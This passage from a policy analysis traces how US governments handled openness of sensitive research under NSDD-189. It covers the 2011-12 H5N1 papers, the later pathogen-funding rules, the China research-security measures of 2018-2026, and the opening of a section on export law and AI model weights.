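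## The H5N1 influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

The Air Force had treated Roth's project as military from the start. The US government faced a harder test of NSDD-189 in 2011, when two civilian medical projects it had openly funded produced results that its advisers thought too dangerous to publish in full.

Both projects concerned H5N1, a bird influenza virus. It rarely infects people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Nearly all the patients caught it from poultry, because the virus did not pass easily between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several groups to study whether it could gain the ability to do so.

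Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made versions of the H5N1 virus that spread between mammals. Their results might help health officials spot a dangerous strain in nature, but might also help someone make one. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka his to the British journal *Nature*. NIH did not realize that the results could be misused until after the papers had been submitted.

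### The request to redact

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on biological research that could be misused, to review the papers. Eight members began receiving them by FedEx on October 12, 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The full board soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks.

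The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and the main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The board also urged the government to find a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, passed the request to the authors and editors.

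The request was not binding, because the board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The department had no authority over publishers either, and it had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a worrying paper. The Congressional Research Service traced the general policy to NSDD-189, under which the government bars publication of fundamental research only if the security concern is serious enough to classify the research.

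The directive was only part of the explanation. Even without it, *Science* could have invoked the First Amendment, and *Nature* was based outside the United States. Classification would also have worked poorly. Fouchier's laboratory was Dutch, and he had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Health officials in countries where the virus was spreading would have needed special permission from Washington to read the classified details.

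Both groups reluctantly agreed to the redactions, and both journals delayed publication. Like the cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA, the groups cooperated voluntarily, but the board asked them to remove much more.

### Why nobody could share the missing details

In December officials said they would try to set up a secure system for sharing the details. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the government had led members to expect one. When the board met again in March, officials said "various legal and security impediments" made such a system impossible.

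Export law was one of the impediments, because the two groups lost the exemption for fundamental research when they agreed to limit who could read their papers. American and Dutch export controls then applied to their work, and the scientists could no longer discuss it freely with colleagues abroad. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting needed special licenses to read the new drafts, and could read them only on paper copies they had to return.

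The government had asked for voluntary restraint, but because of how the exemption was written, agreeing to the request brought the scientists under compulsory controls. This gave other researchers a reason to refuse similar requests.

Limiting the details to selected scientists would also have been difficult in practice, because someone would have had to store them, decide who qualified to see them, and penalize anyone who passed them on. Countries supplied influenza samples under an international agreement that linked access to the samples with sharing the benefits of the research, and WHO worried that some countries might stop sending samples if the United States withheld results. A group of experts that WHO convened in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full.

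The health department eventually decided that controlled sharing was infeasible for these papers, which left the board to choose between full publication and none. The Corson panel's gray-area terms would not have solved the problem, because they let an agency ask for changes to a paper but did not provide for showing the omitted passages to selected readers.

### The board's reversal

On March 29 and 30, 2012, the board considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

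According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone endanger the public in the near term. They also thought the findings might improve monitoring of the virus and help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. They worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

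The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately. They disagreed with the majority about how dangerous his modified virus still was. They also doubted the benefits, because existing monitoring could not detect a fast-spreading strain in time and the changes seen in the laboratory might not occur in nature. One of them wrote to NIH that the review was flawed and had led to flawed decisions.

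GBH's report describes the lack of a sharing system as a big reason for the board's change of position, but the board's findings give more weight to the revised papers, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. It is hard to tell how much the lack of a system influenced the vote. Outsiders could not see the unpublished data or the briefing, so they could not fully check the board's reasoning. The majority and minority both agreed that the government still needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

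The board's test allowed restrictions on information that someone could directly misuse to cause "a significant and near-term risk" to the public, or whose risks were too great for any benefit to justify. The first part resembles the Corson panel's criterion of a significant near-term military advantage. The second part goes further because it would allow restrictions on a result that might take years to misuse, if the possible harm were large enough.

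Both journals published their papers. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication. Its editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting readership in the future. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them. A dispute in the Netherlands delayed the paper in *Science* by several more weeks.

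### The Dutch export license

European Union rules require a license to export certain information useful for biological weapons, but exempt basic scientific research. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed a license before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Fouchier and his lawyers thought the exemption covered the paper. He told NPR that once he submitted it, the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish it, so the government wanted to act first.

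Fouchier at first resisted applying for an export license, but later applied. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he sent the paper without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Dutch government held a hearing on April 23, 2012, and granted the license four days later, according to Avian Flu Diary's *Dutch Govt. Grants Fouchier Export License For H5N1 Research* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

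Erasmus Medical Center then sued over the principle. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, the court said that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" that went beyond basic research. It also held that exceptions to the export rules should be read strictly and that scientists had no right to decide whether their own work was basic research.

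In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the lower court's ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had received the license it asked for, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was basic. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that scientists still generally believed they needed a license. Anyone who wanted to contest the requirement would have to go to court before applying.

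The Haarlem court's reasoning would not apply easily in American law. NSDD-189 covers applied research too, so a practical goal does not disqualify a project. The Dutch exemption depended on the purpose of the work. Van der Bruggen noted that Fouchier called his work fundamental research in the export dispute but elsewhere said it was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

The American definition also has a weakness. In 2012 Clif Burns of Export Law Blog asked whether a few researchers could turn sensitive material into fundamental research simply by deciding to publish it. He saw no good alternative test and concluded that governments should control truly sensitive information through classification rather than export law. This is close to the position Reagan adopted in 1985, except that Reagan's policy also allowed restrictions set by statute.

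### Control before the experiment

By the time the board saw the papers, the groups had finished the experiments and Fouchier had spoken about his in public. The board concluded that the government should identify such risks early in a project. At the end of March 2012, the White House released a policy requiring agencies to do this.

The policy covered federally funded research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. Agencies had to assess the risks and agree on precautions with the researchers. These could include limits on how the results were communicated. If the precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end the funding. Epstein writes that the policy would have caught the H5N1 projects when the groups first proposed them.

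In its first review, NIH found 785 projects using the listed pathogens and toxins and judged ten of them to be of concern. Seven of the ten involved influenza.

The government tightened the rules several times over the next 12 years. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped funding some experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. In 2017 the health department resumed funding under a new system in which officials above the funding agency reviewed proposals to create potential pandemic pathogens. The 2017 guidance required only that results be "responsibly communicated," whereas a 2013 framework for H5N1 research had required that researchers expect to share their results "broadly."

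The 2017 system reviewed four proposals in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of the research it was meant to cover.

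### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, and to replace the existing policy. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work with any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers all biological agents instead of a fixed list. If a project only might have one of these outcomes, an independent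 board must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Work that uses only computers, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded laboratory work, but institutions that receive federal life-science money must report any such work that meets the definitions. A working group is considering broader controls on private research, but these would need further legislation.

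The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions and until mid-January 2027 to add the new terms to their awards. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

Even some supporters of stricter rules criticized the wording. 虎嗅网 reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, while Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

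### Whether the new rules respect NSDD-189

Funding restrictions can be defended as consistent with NSDD-189 because the directive has never obliged the government to fund anything. Refusing a grant does not make a result secret, and a scientist can look for money elsewhere. Deciding in advance also fits the directive's procedure, which requires agencies to consider classification before they award a grant. Much of the concern is also about a virus escaping from a laboratory, which secrecy would not prevent. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) also denies any intention of hindering basic or applied research or its publication.

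This argument works for the funding ban but not for conditions on work the government funds. The 2026 policy requires a plan for reducing the risks of each project the independent board has reviewed. The plan's safeguards can include telling journal publishers about a paper before submitting it and "other information sharing management." Researchers must accept the plan to receive funding. If a plan limits what they can publish, it restricts the reporting of unclassified research, which NSDD-189 forbids unless a statute allows it. The policy does not mention the directive, but it cites a 2022 law on pathogen research. Officials could therefore invoke the exception for statutes, though it is unclear whether that law authorizes limits on publication.

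The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2013 that the first of these policies "may create significant exceptions" to the general rule of openness. It also warned that a project would lose its exemption from export controls if its papers underwent a security review before publication. Under the Commerce Department's current rules, however, the results can regain the exemption once the researchers have met the government's conditions and are free to publish.

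According to a statement posted by the National Academies, the government had asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts for possible limits on communication in more than a decade. A narrow exception for such papers might do less damage than classification, which would stop most university scientists from using the results. But the 2026 policy applies to many more pathogens than the 2012 one did, and it leaves universities to judge in advance which projects might qualify.

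Review before funding also cannot catch a result that nobody expects. In 2001, scientists looking for a way to control pests unexpectedly found changes to mousepox, a mouse virus, that made vaccination against it ineffective. Under the 2026 policy, researchers who unexpectedly get such a result must stop work and, in the most serious cases, notify the government within 24 hours. But they would already have the result, so unless their grant limited publication, the government would again have to choose between classifying it and asking them not to publish it.

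## Research security and China since 2018

The 2026 pathogen policy mostly determines which experiments the government will fund. Since 2018, agencies have also examined the scientists they fund, including where else they work, who else funds them and which foreign institutions they work with. Officials call these measures research security, and most of them are a response to China. NSDD-189 does not plainly forbid them, because it bars restrictions on the conduct and reporting of research but does not entitle anyone to a grant.

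According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), classification and export controls deal with information, whereas research security policies deal mainly with the relationships and behavior of people doing federally funded research. Suppose a chemist who runs a laboratory in Shanghai every summer applies for a grant to study battery materials. The research is unclassified and she can publish all of it, but the agency may ask for her Shanghai contract, tell her to give up the post, or fund someone else.

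### The National Science Board's statement

In October 2018, the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, issued a one-page statement that "strongly reaffirms the principle behind" NSDD-189 (National Science Board, 2018). The board quoted the directive's policies on openness and classification but not its exception for restrictions set by statute.

The board defended NSDD-189 but accepted that openness could be harmful in some areas and that later policies might go further. It asked officials considering restrictions "beyond NSDD-189" to involve everyone affected and to consider both risks and benefits. It also asked universities that received NSF money to apply their conflict-of-interest rules rigorously. Many later policies built on this last request.

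### The China Initiative

Nine days later, on November 1, 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department program to prosecute the theft of trade secrets and other economic espionage. One of its goals was to pursue "non-traditional collectors," such as university researchers whom China had recruited to pass on technology.

The department did not define what counted as a China Initiative case, so outsiders compiled their own counts. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with 148 individual defendants, about 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Forty defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Most of the others still faced charges, but many were abroad and unlikely ever to stand trial. The conviction rate of about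 a quarter therefore understates the program's success in court.

Its record against professors was poor, however. Prosecutors usually charged them with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from a university or federal agency, not with stealing anything:

- Anming Hu taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, as J. Reece Roth had. Prosecutors accused him of concealing a post in Beijing from NASA. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him.
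- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, faced charges of failing to disclose Chinese ties in a grant application. The government dropped the case in January 2022.
- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the fourth in July 2024.
- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted in December 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment program and of tax offenses. He served six months of home confinement and later took a post in Shenzhen.

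NSDD-189 did not protect scientists charged with lying on forms, because lying on a form can be a crime even when the research is completely open. A conviction such as Lieber's is therefore not evidence that China gained any technology.

In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative. He did not accept that prosecutors had acted out of racial bias, but thought grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department continued to bring cases involving China and said it would be more careful with those about grant disclosures.

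### JASON's defense of the directive

The NSF meanwhile asked JASON whether to control some fields of fundamental research more tightly. JASON is a group of scientists who have advised the government on defense and technology since 1960. Its report *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) advised against tighter controls.

JASON spoke to university leaders, intelligence officials and law enforcement. It sorted improper foreign influence into rewards, deception, coercion and theft. The Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese program to recruit leading scientists from abroad, could involve several of these. JASON saw nothing wrong with offering a scientist a salary and a laboratory, since American universities do the same, but it objected to contracts that required scientists to hide the arrangement from their employers. A scientist who had kept such a secret could be threatened with exposure.

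Deception seemed to be the most common problem. JASON cited a study that searched co-authored papers for undisclosed military connections and found 188 scholars in the United States affiliated with foreign military institutions. This is evidence of concealment, and perhaps of an attempt to collect technology, but it does not show what, if anything, the scholars took home.

The evidence of theft was mostly anecdotal. Some JASON members had seen foreign scholars pass on sensitive information from their own research groups. But some of what officials interpreted as theft looked to JASON like normal academic sharing, such as a professor helping a former postdoctoral researcher set up a laboratory abroad. The Corson panel had the same difficulty telling theft from normal academic activity when it considered Soviet visitors who spent a lot of time in the library.

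JASON concluded that the threat was real and seemed to be growing, but that its scale remained "poorly defined." It explained that intelligence agencies try to warn policymakers early and seldom have meaningful statistics. Professors wanted proof, but officials often told them it was classified.

JASON was much firmer on NSDD-189, calling it a "cornerstone" of fundamental research and asking the NSF to support reaffirming it. It judged further controls on areas of fundamental research "neither feasible nor desirable" for three main reasons. First, nobody could clearly define the limits of a field such as artificial intelligence, which researchers were using in biology, chemistry and mechanical engineering. Second, fields changed too fast for past research to reliably show what would matter later. Third, even if officials could define a field, restricting who could work in it would shrink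 the talent pool the country needed to advance it.

JASON also rejected using controlled unclassified information as a middle category. The system covered 125 kinds of information by then, and none directly concerned the conduct of academic research. JASON thought a new category would be useless unless work in a whole field was "born controlled," meaning restricted until a reviewer released it. It preferred classifying narrowly defined areas.

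JASON overstated the directive's legal force in one passage. It noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, had incorporated much of the directive's wording, and concluded that the directive's principles were "the law of the land." But the regulation applies to contracts, and the NSF funds most of its research through grants.

JASON wanted fuller disclosure rather than restrictions on results. Scientists would report all their positions, funding and obligations, and universities and the NSF would treat a failure to report as seriously as falsifying data. JASON thought its proposals would do little damage even if the intelligence agencies were wrong and there was no substantial threat, because better disclosure would make the academic system fairer anyway. This is a good argument, but it depends on officials treating honest mistakes differently from lies,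 which the China Initiative had not always done.

According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the NSF noted in its reply that it had recently clarified its requirement that applicants disclose all their research support. It planned to use the information to judge whether applicants had time for the work, find overlapping grants and help identify breaches of research integrity.

### NSPM-33 and the disclosure rules

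On January 14, 2021, six days before leaving office, President Trump made disclosure a government-wide policy in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). The White House's *NSPM-33* (2021) adopts NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research in its first section and does not revoke the earlier directive. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding National Security Presidential Memorandum* presented the new policy as a way to keep government-supported research open.

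President Biden kept the memorandum and issued guidance on it in January 2022. Under the guidance, applicants for federal research money must disclose all the resources available for their work, foreign or domestic, in cash or in kind. If a Chinese university lends the battery chemist a laboratory and pays two of her students, she has to list the laboratory and the students' pay.

NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science money to run a research security program, and it directs agencies to share information about people and institutions that break the disclosure rules. The White House science office issued its standard requirements for university programs only in July 2024 and gave agencies until January 2025 to submit plans to carry them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026).

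Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which requires scientists who apply for federal grants to certify that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent recruitment program. They must renew the certification and take security training every year. NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, so it would allow these requirements even if they counted as restrictions on the conduct of research.

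The NSF now also requires grant recipients to keep copies of their foreign contracts and hand them over on request, according to its *Important Notice*. JASON had recommended in 2019 that scientists in talent programs disclose the full contract.

The Federation of American Scientists has criticized this approach for protecting "the government's money from people" without protecting ideas. A foreign government can still read a paper or recruit the graduate student who wrote it. The federation wants officials to focus on risky technologies and on private companies, which produce most patented or sensitive technology. Its criticism is partly fair, but protecting the ideas in university research would require restricting publication, which NSDD-189 was meant to prevent.

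### Risk management and the return of the gray area

In September 2022 a National Academies committee published *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage*. Patrick Gallagher, the chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh, and Susan Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence, led the committee. It thought the traditional method of restricting access to a list of critical technologies was becoming less effective, because the United States no longer led in every field and many important technologies were now platforms that people worldwide used and improved. The committee recommended managing specific risks instead, and warned that poorly chosen restrictions could cause the country to lose its technological lead.

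The committee's reasoning is close to the Corson panel's "security by accomplishment," but changes since 1982 had both strengthened and weakened that argument. China's scientific progress makes the United States less likely to be the only source of a result, which was one of the panel's conditions for restricting research. But the panel had also relied on Americans turning discoveries into products faster than the Soviet Union could, and nobody can safely assume the same advantage over China in fields such as artificial intelligence or hypersonic weapons.

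The NSF again asked JASON for advice on identifying sensitive research, partly because the CHIPS Act had given the agency new duties. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) quotes the Corson panel's passage on the gray area and remarks that the country was discussing the same thing 40 years later. It concludes that the principles behind unrestricted fundamental research "remain valid," but that cases of substantial risk call for new approaches.

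JASON proposed judging individual projects instead of whole fields, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. A project would count as sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security. The applicant and an NSF program officer would make this judgment before scientific reviewers saw the proposal. They would also consider how close the research was to a working application. If they found the project sensitive, the researcher, the university and the NSF would negotiate protections.

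For example, a proposal to model how air behaves at very high speeds might raise no concern, while a proposal to test a heat shield shaped for a missile might raise some. A list of sensitive fields could class both as "hypersonics."

Like the Corson panel's plan, this one uses narrow criteria and terms that the university accepts in advance. The Pentagon's old objection to those criteria also applies here, because an NSF program officer is not obviously better able than a contract officer to predict a military effect.

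JASON advised the NSF to be cautious about adding any formal limits on access or publication to a grant, since they would raise costs and discourage some people from doing the research at all. JASON's 2019 recommendations were described as "still entirely relevant" in slides about the study at a COGR meeting.

The same COGR slides describe openness as "often" a net benefit to national security, which leaves room for exceptions. In 2019, JASON opposed intermediate boundaries around areas of research, but it later accepted negotiated protections for individual projects. If those protections limited who could see unclassified results, the NSF would need a statute to make them consistent with NSDD-189.

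One reason for the change was China's behavior. JASON found that China was steering fundamental research toward military needs and restricting the flow of information out of the country. Both practices could severely reduce what Americans gain from working with Chinese institutions.

### The Pentagon's risk reviews

The Pentagon had started reviewing its own grants by then. In June 2023 Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, issued a policy on security reviews of fundamental research. Program managers first choose proposals on scientific merit. Reviewers then check the senior researchers' disclosures against a table called the decision matrix.

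The matrix covers four kinds of foreign tie: membership in talent recruitment programs, funding from countries of concern, patents filed in those countries on US-funded inventions, and links to institutions on government blacklists. The Pentagon grades each tie by how serious and recent it is. At the lowest grade it does nothing. At higher grades it suggests, recommends or requires steps to reduce the risk, such as training, more frequent reports or giving up a foreign post. It rejects the proposal if a required step is impossible. Since August 2024, current membership in a malign talent program has disqualified a researcher.

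Suppose the battery chemist applies to the Pentagon for funding. If she had a Chinese grant that ended years ago, the Pentagon might only suggest that she take extra training. If she still holds a post at a blacklisted university, she may have to resign from it. She can publish the same battery research in either case.

JASON classed this method as "researcher-based exclusion lists," in contrast to the Energy Department's practice of identifying critical technologies. The exclusion method is easier to reconcile with NSDD-189 than the contract clauses of the 2000s were, because it leaves publication alone and depends on a scientist's ties instead of citizenship. But it still affects the conduct of the research if the Pentagon makes a university replace a team member.

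### The House committee's counts

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party thought the reviews were far too weak. In September 2024 the committee's Republican majority, with the House education committee, reported finding about 8,800 papers published over roughly a decade that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had at least one co-author at a Chinese institution. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors connected to China's defense research and industry.

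A second report, in September 2025, covered the two years after Shyu's policy. It counted more than 1,400 papers from projects that had received more than $2.5 billion, and over half of the papers were written with organizations tied to China's defense sector. The committee criticized Pentagon officials who had defended leaving research open if it was neither classified nor controlled, which is essentially the position of NSDD-189.

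These counts show that Pentagon-funded scientists often worked with Chinese military institutions, and that the 2023 policy had not stopped them. They are weaker evidence of harm. A paper can acknowledge a grant that paid for only one author's share of the work, so the $2.5 billion is not what the government spent on joint research, and perhaps little or none of it went to China. The papers were also public, so if China gained something that other readers did not, it was probably know-how from working with the Americans. A list of papers cannot measure that, or what the Americans learned from their co-authors.

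The 2024 report also examined joint institutes in China, including one in Shenzhen that Georgia Tech ran with Tianjin University. Universities disputed the report. Georgia Tech said the institute had done no research and transferred no technology, though the university had already decided to withdraw from it. Berkeley, which had a joint institute with Tsinghua University, said its researchers did only work whose results were open to the world, but it was also giving up its share.

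The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with certain Chinese and other foreign institutions. The House added it to the annual defense bill in 2025. Universities and hundreds of professors objected that it would punish scientists for collaborations that had been legal at the time, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

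Members of Congress have since introduced H.R. 8901 and S. 4525, on federally funded collaborations with certain foreign entities, and H.R. 1318 and S. 769, on malign talent programs. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described all four only as introduced. Members of both parties have voiced concern about China. At a hearing of the select committee, the Democrat Ro Khanna insisted that the Chinese military must not be able to turn American research into weapons, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

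### The audits of 30 universities

Around the start of 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon announced a new memorandum on the security of fundamental research. In *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, a commentary from the National Defense University, Giordano and DiEuliis (2026) welcomed the memorandum for treating security and innovation as equals. Reagan's directive had instead emphasized the free exchange of ideas as a source of security.

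In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their financial and research ties with China, Russia and Iran by August 31 (AIP, *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*, 2026). Harvard and MIT were among them (ThePrint, *US’ new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities*, 2026). The universities had to end any arrangements the Pentagon considered a problem or lose funding (Hollingsworth, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*, 2026). Most of the partners in question were Chinese universities and military training institutions (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026).

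The Pentagon announced in October that all 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to institutions on its "Section 1286 list," a blacklist it had updated in July. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions," according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, for acting quickly and doing more than the minimum.

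The 80 actions average fewer than three per university, and some were precautionary steps against institutions that were not on the blacklist. The total does not measure how much technology the universities lost. But the audits worked much faster than the 2023 reviews, which look at one proposal at a time. They also covered all of a university's partnerships, including some that may have had nothing to do with Pentagon grants. Higher education groups opposed the audits, according to The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026).

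### The 2026 strategy and the NSF's proposed ban

The White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) the same week that news of the audits broke. It was the first under that title since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). One of the strategy's four aims is to protect science from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation." The White House added that this protection must respect Americans' rights and not unduly slow innovation. The strategy's overview does not mention NSDD-189.

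The White House science and technology strategy calls for automated security vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects, and more counterintelligence help for research centers, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). These measures extend NSPM-33, under which the government relies mostly on scientists' own disclosures. AIP reported that the strategy also tightens restrictions on transferring know-how to China in fields such as artificial intelligence, quantum information and semiconductors.

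The NSF's plans come closer to a direct conflict with NSDD-189. On July 8, 2026, the agency announced that it would prohibit its money from being used for research with organizations on several government blacklists. The lead scientists on a grant would be barred from holding a post at such an organization, taking research money from it or working with its employees on the funded project. The NSF intended to apply the ban in the fiscal year beginning in October.

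Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a law firm's advice to universities, points out that the NSF had not defined "collaboration," which could cover joint papers, visiting scholars or shared data. A university that knowingly or recklessly certified compliance while breaking the rule could face heavy damages for making a false claim against the government.

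Research groups objected to this and other parts of the NSF's draft rules for grants. *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reports that the biologists' federation FASEB supported the goal of stronger research security but warned that some provisions could undermine the draft's own aims. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals by December 4. Research groups still feared that the weaker version would complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

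### Whether NSDD-189 is still in force

No president appears to have revoked NSDD-189. JASON described it in 2019 as "still operative," and in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that its principles "largely govern" federal research policy. But recent officials have said less about it than their predecessors did. NSPM-33 takes a definition from it, and the Congressional Research Service's November 2026 overview of research security, a shorter paper than the one from 2025, does not mention it. The National Science Board, one of the directive's defenders, may no longer exist. In April 2026, The Science Coalition (2026), an association of research universities, protested the board's reported dismantling.

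Whether the newer policies comply with the directive depends on what each one does. Disclosure rules and training do not restrict the conduct or reporting of research in any ordinary sense. The ban on malign talent programs is based on a statute. The Pentagon uses its matrix mostly to decide whom to fund, though some of the matrix's remedies affect who does the work.

The NSF's proposed ban is the hardest to defend. A scientist who already has a grant for unclassified research could not work on it with a colleague at a blacklisted university. That restricts the conduct of fundamental research and goes beyond export law, which generally lets the two work together on material they intend to publish. Defending the ban as a condition on the NSF's own money would excuse almost any restriction, because the directive applies specifically to federally funded research. The NSF would do better to find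 a statute that authorizes the ban, or to ask the president to change the directive.

### Evidence of theft and of lost talent

The case for research security rests on solid evidence that China has tried to obtain American research and that some scientists have hidden their ties to China. In the Corson panel's terms, this evidence establishes attempts and some transfers. As in 1982, there is much less public evidence that university research made a difference to a weapon. Intelligence agencies may know of cases they cannot discuss. JASON saw classified evidence in 2019 and took the threat seriously, but could not say how large it was.

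The evidence of lost talent is also incomplete. In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yu Xie and colleagues reported on a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. The researchers also found that more scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions after the China Initiative began, but the pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the increase.

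The National Institutes of Health investigated scientists' undisclosed foreign ties, mostly outside the courts. *Science* reported that by early 2023 the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Some had broken serious rules, but the public could not judge most of the cases because universities handled them in private. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) records a call for policies that avoid racial profiling and give researchers due process.

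Deterring foreign students and researchers could do great harm because American science depends so heavily on them. JASON reported that American universities had about 8,600 American and 7,900 foreign full-time graduate students in computer science in 1995, and about 12,500 Americans and 46,000 foreigners in 2015. Even a small drop in the share of foreigners who come or stay could deprive the country of more researchers than the government has ever accused of hiding ties to China.

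Research security is only one reason foreign scientists may stay away. In September 2026 the government began limiting student visas to four years, less time than many doctorates take, although students can apply for an extension. Universities and unions have sued over the limit. The government has also tried to charge employers $100,000 for skilled-worker visas. AIP has linked a recent exodus of foreign scientists to visa policy and cuts in science funding. These measures are hard to reconcile with the August strategy, which calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent."

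On this evidence, disclosure rules are easy to justify. They burden researchers little if officials apply them fairly, and they address concealment, the best-documented part of the problem. Bans on whole categories of collaboration need stronger evidence, because they also stop harmless work that may benefit Americans more than their partners. The government could supply some of that evidence by showing universities the scale of the problem, as JASON asked in 2019.

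## Export law, published research and AI model weights

NSDD-189 covers little of frontier AI, the most advanced AI, because private companies develop most of it with their own money. Those companies can still use the fundamental research exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but only for work they intend to publish.

### What counts as published

The EAR also exclude information that is already public. The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, applies to unclassified technology or software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." It can be made public through libraries, open conferences, public websites or subscriptions open to anyone. The EAR still cover some encryption software, and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if anyone can download them.

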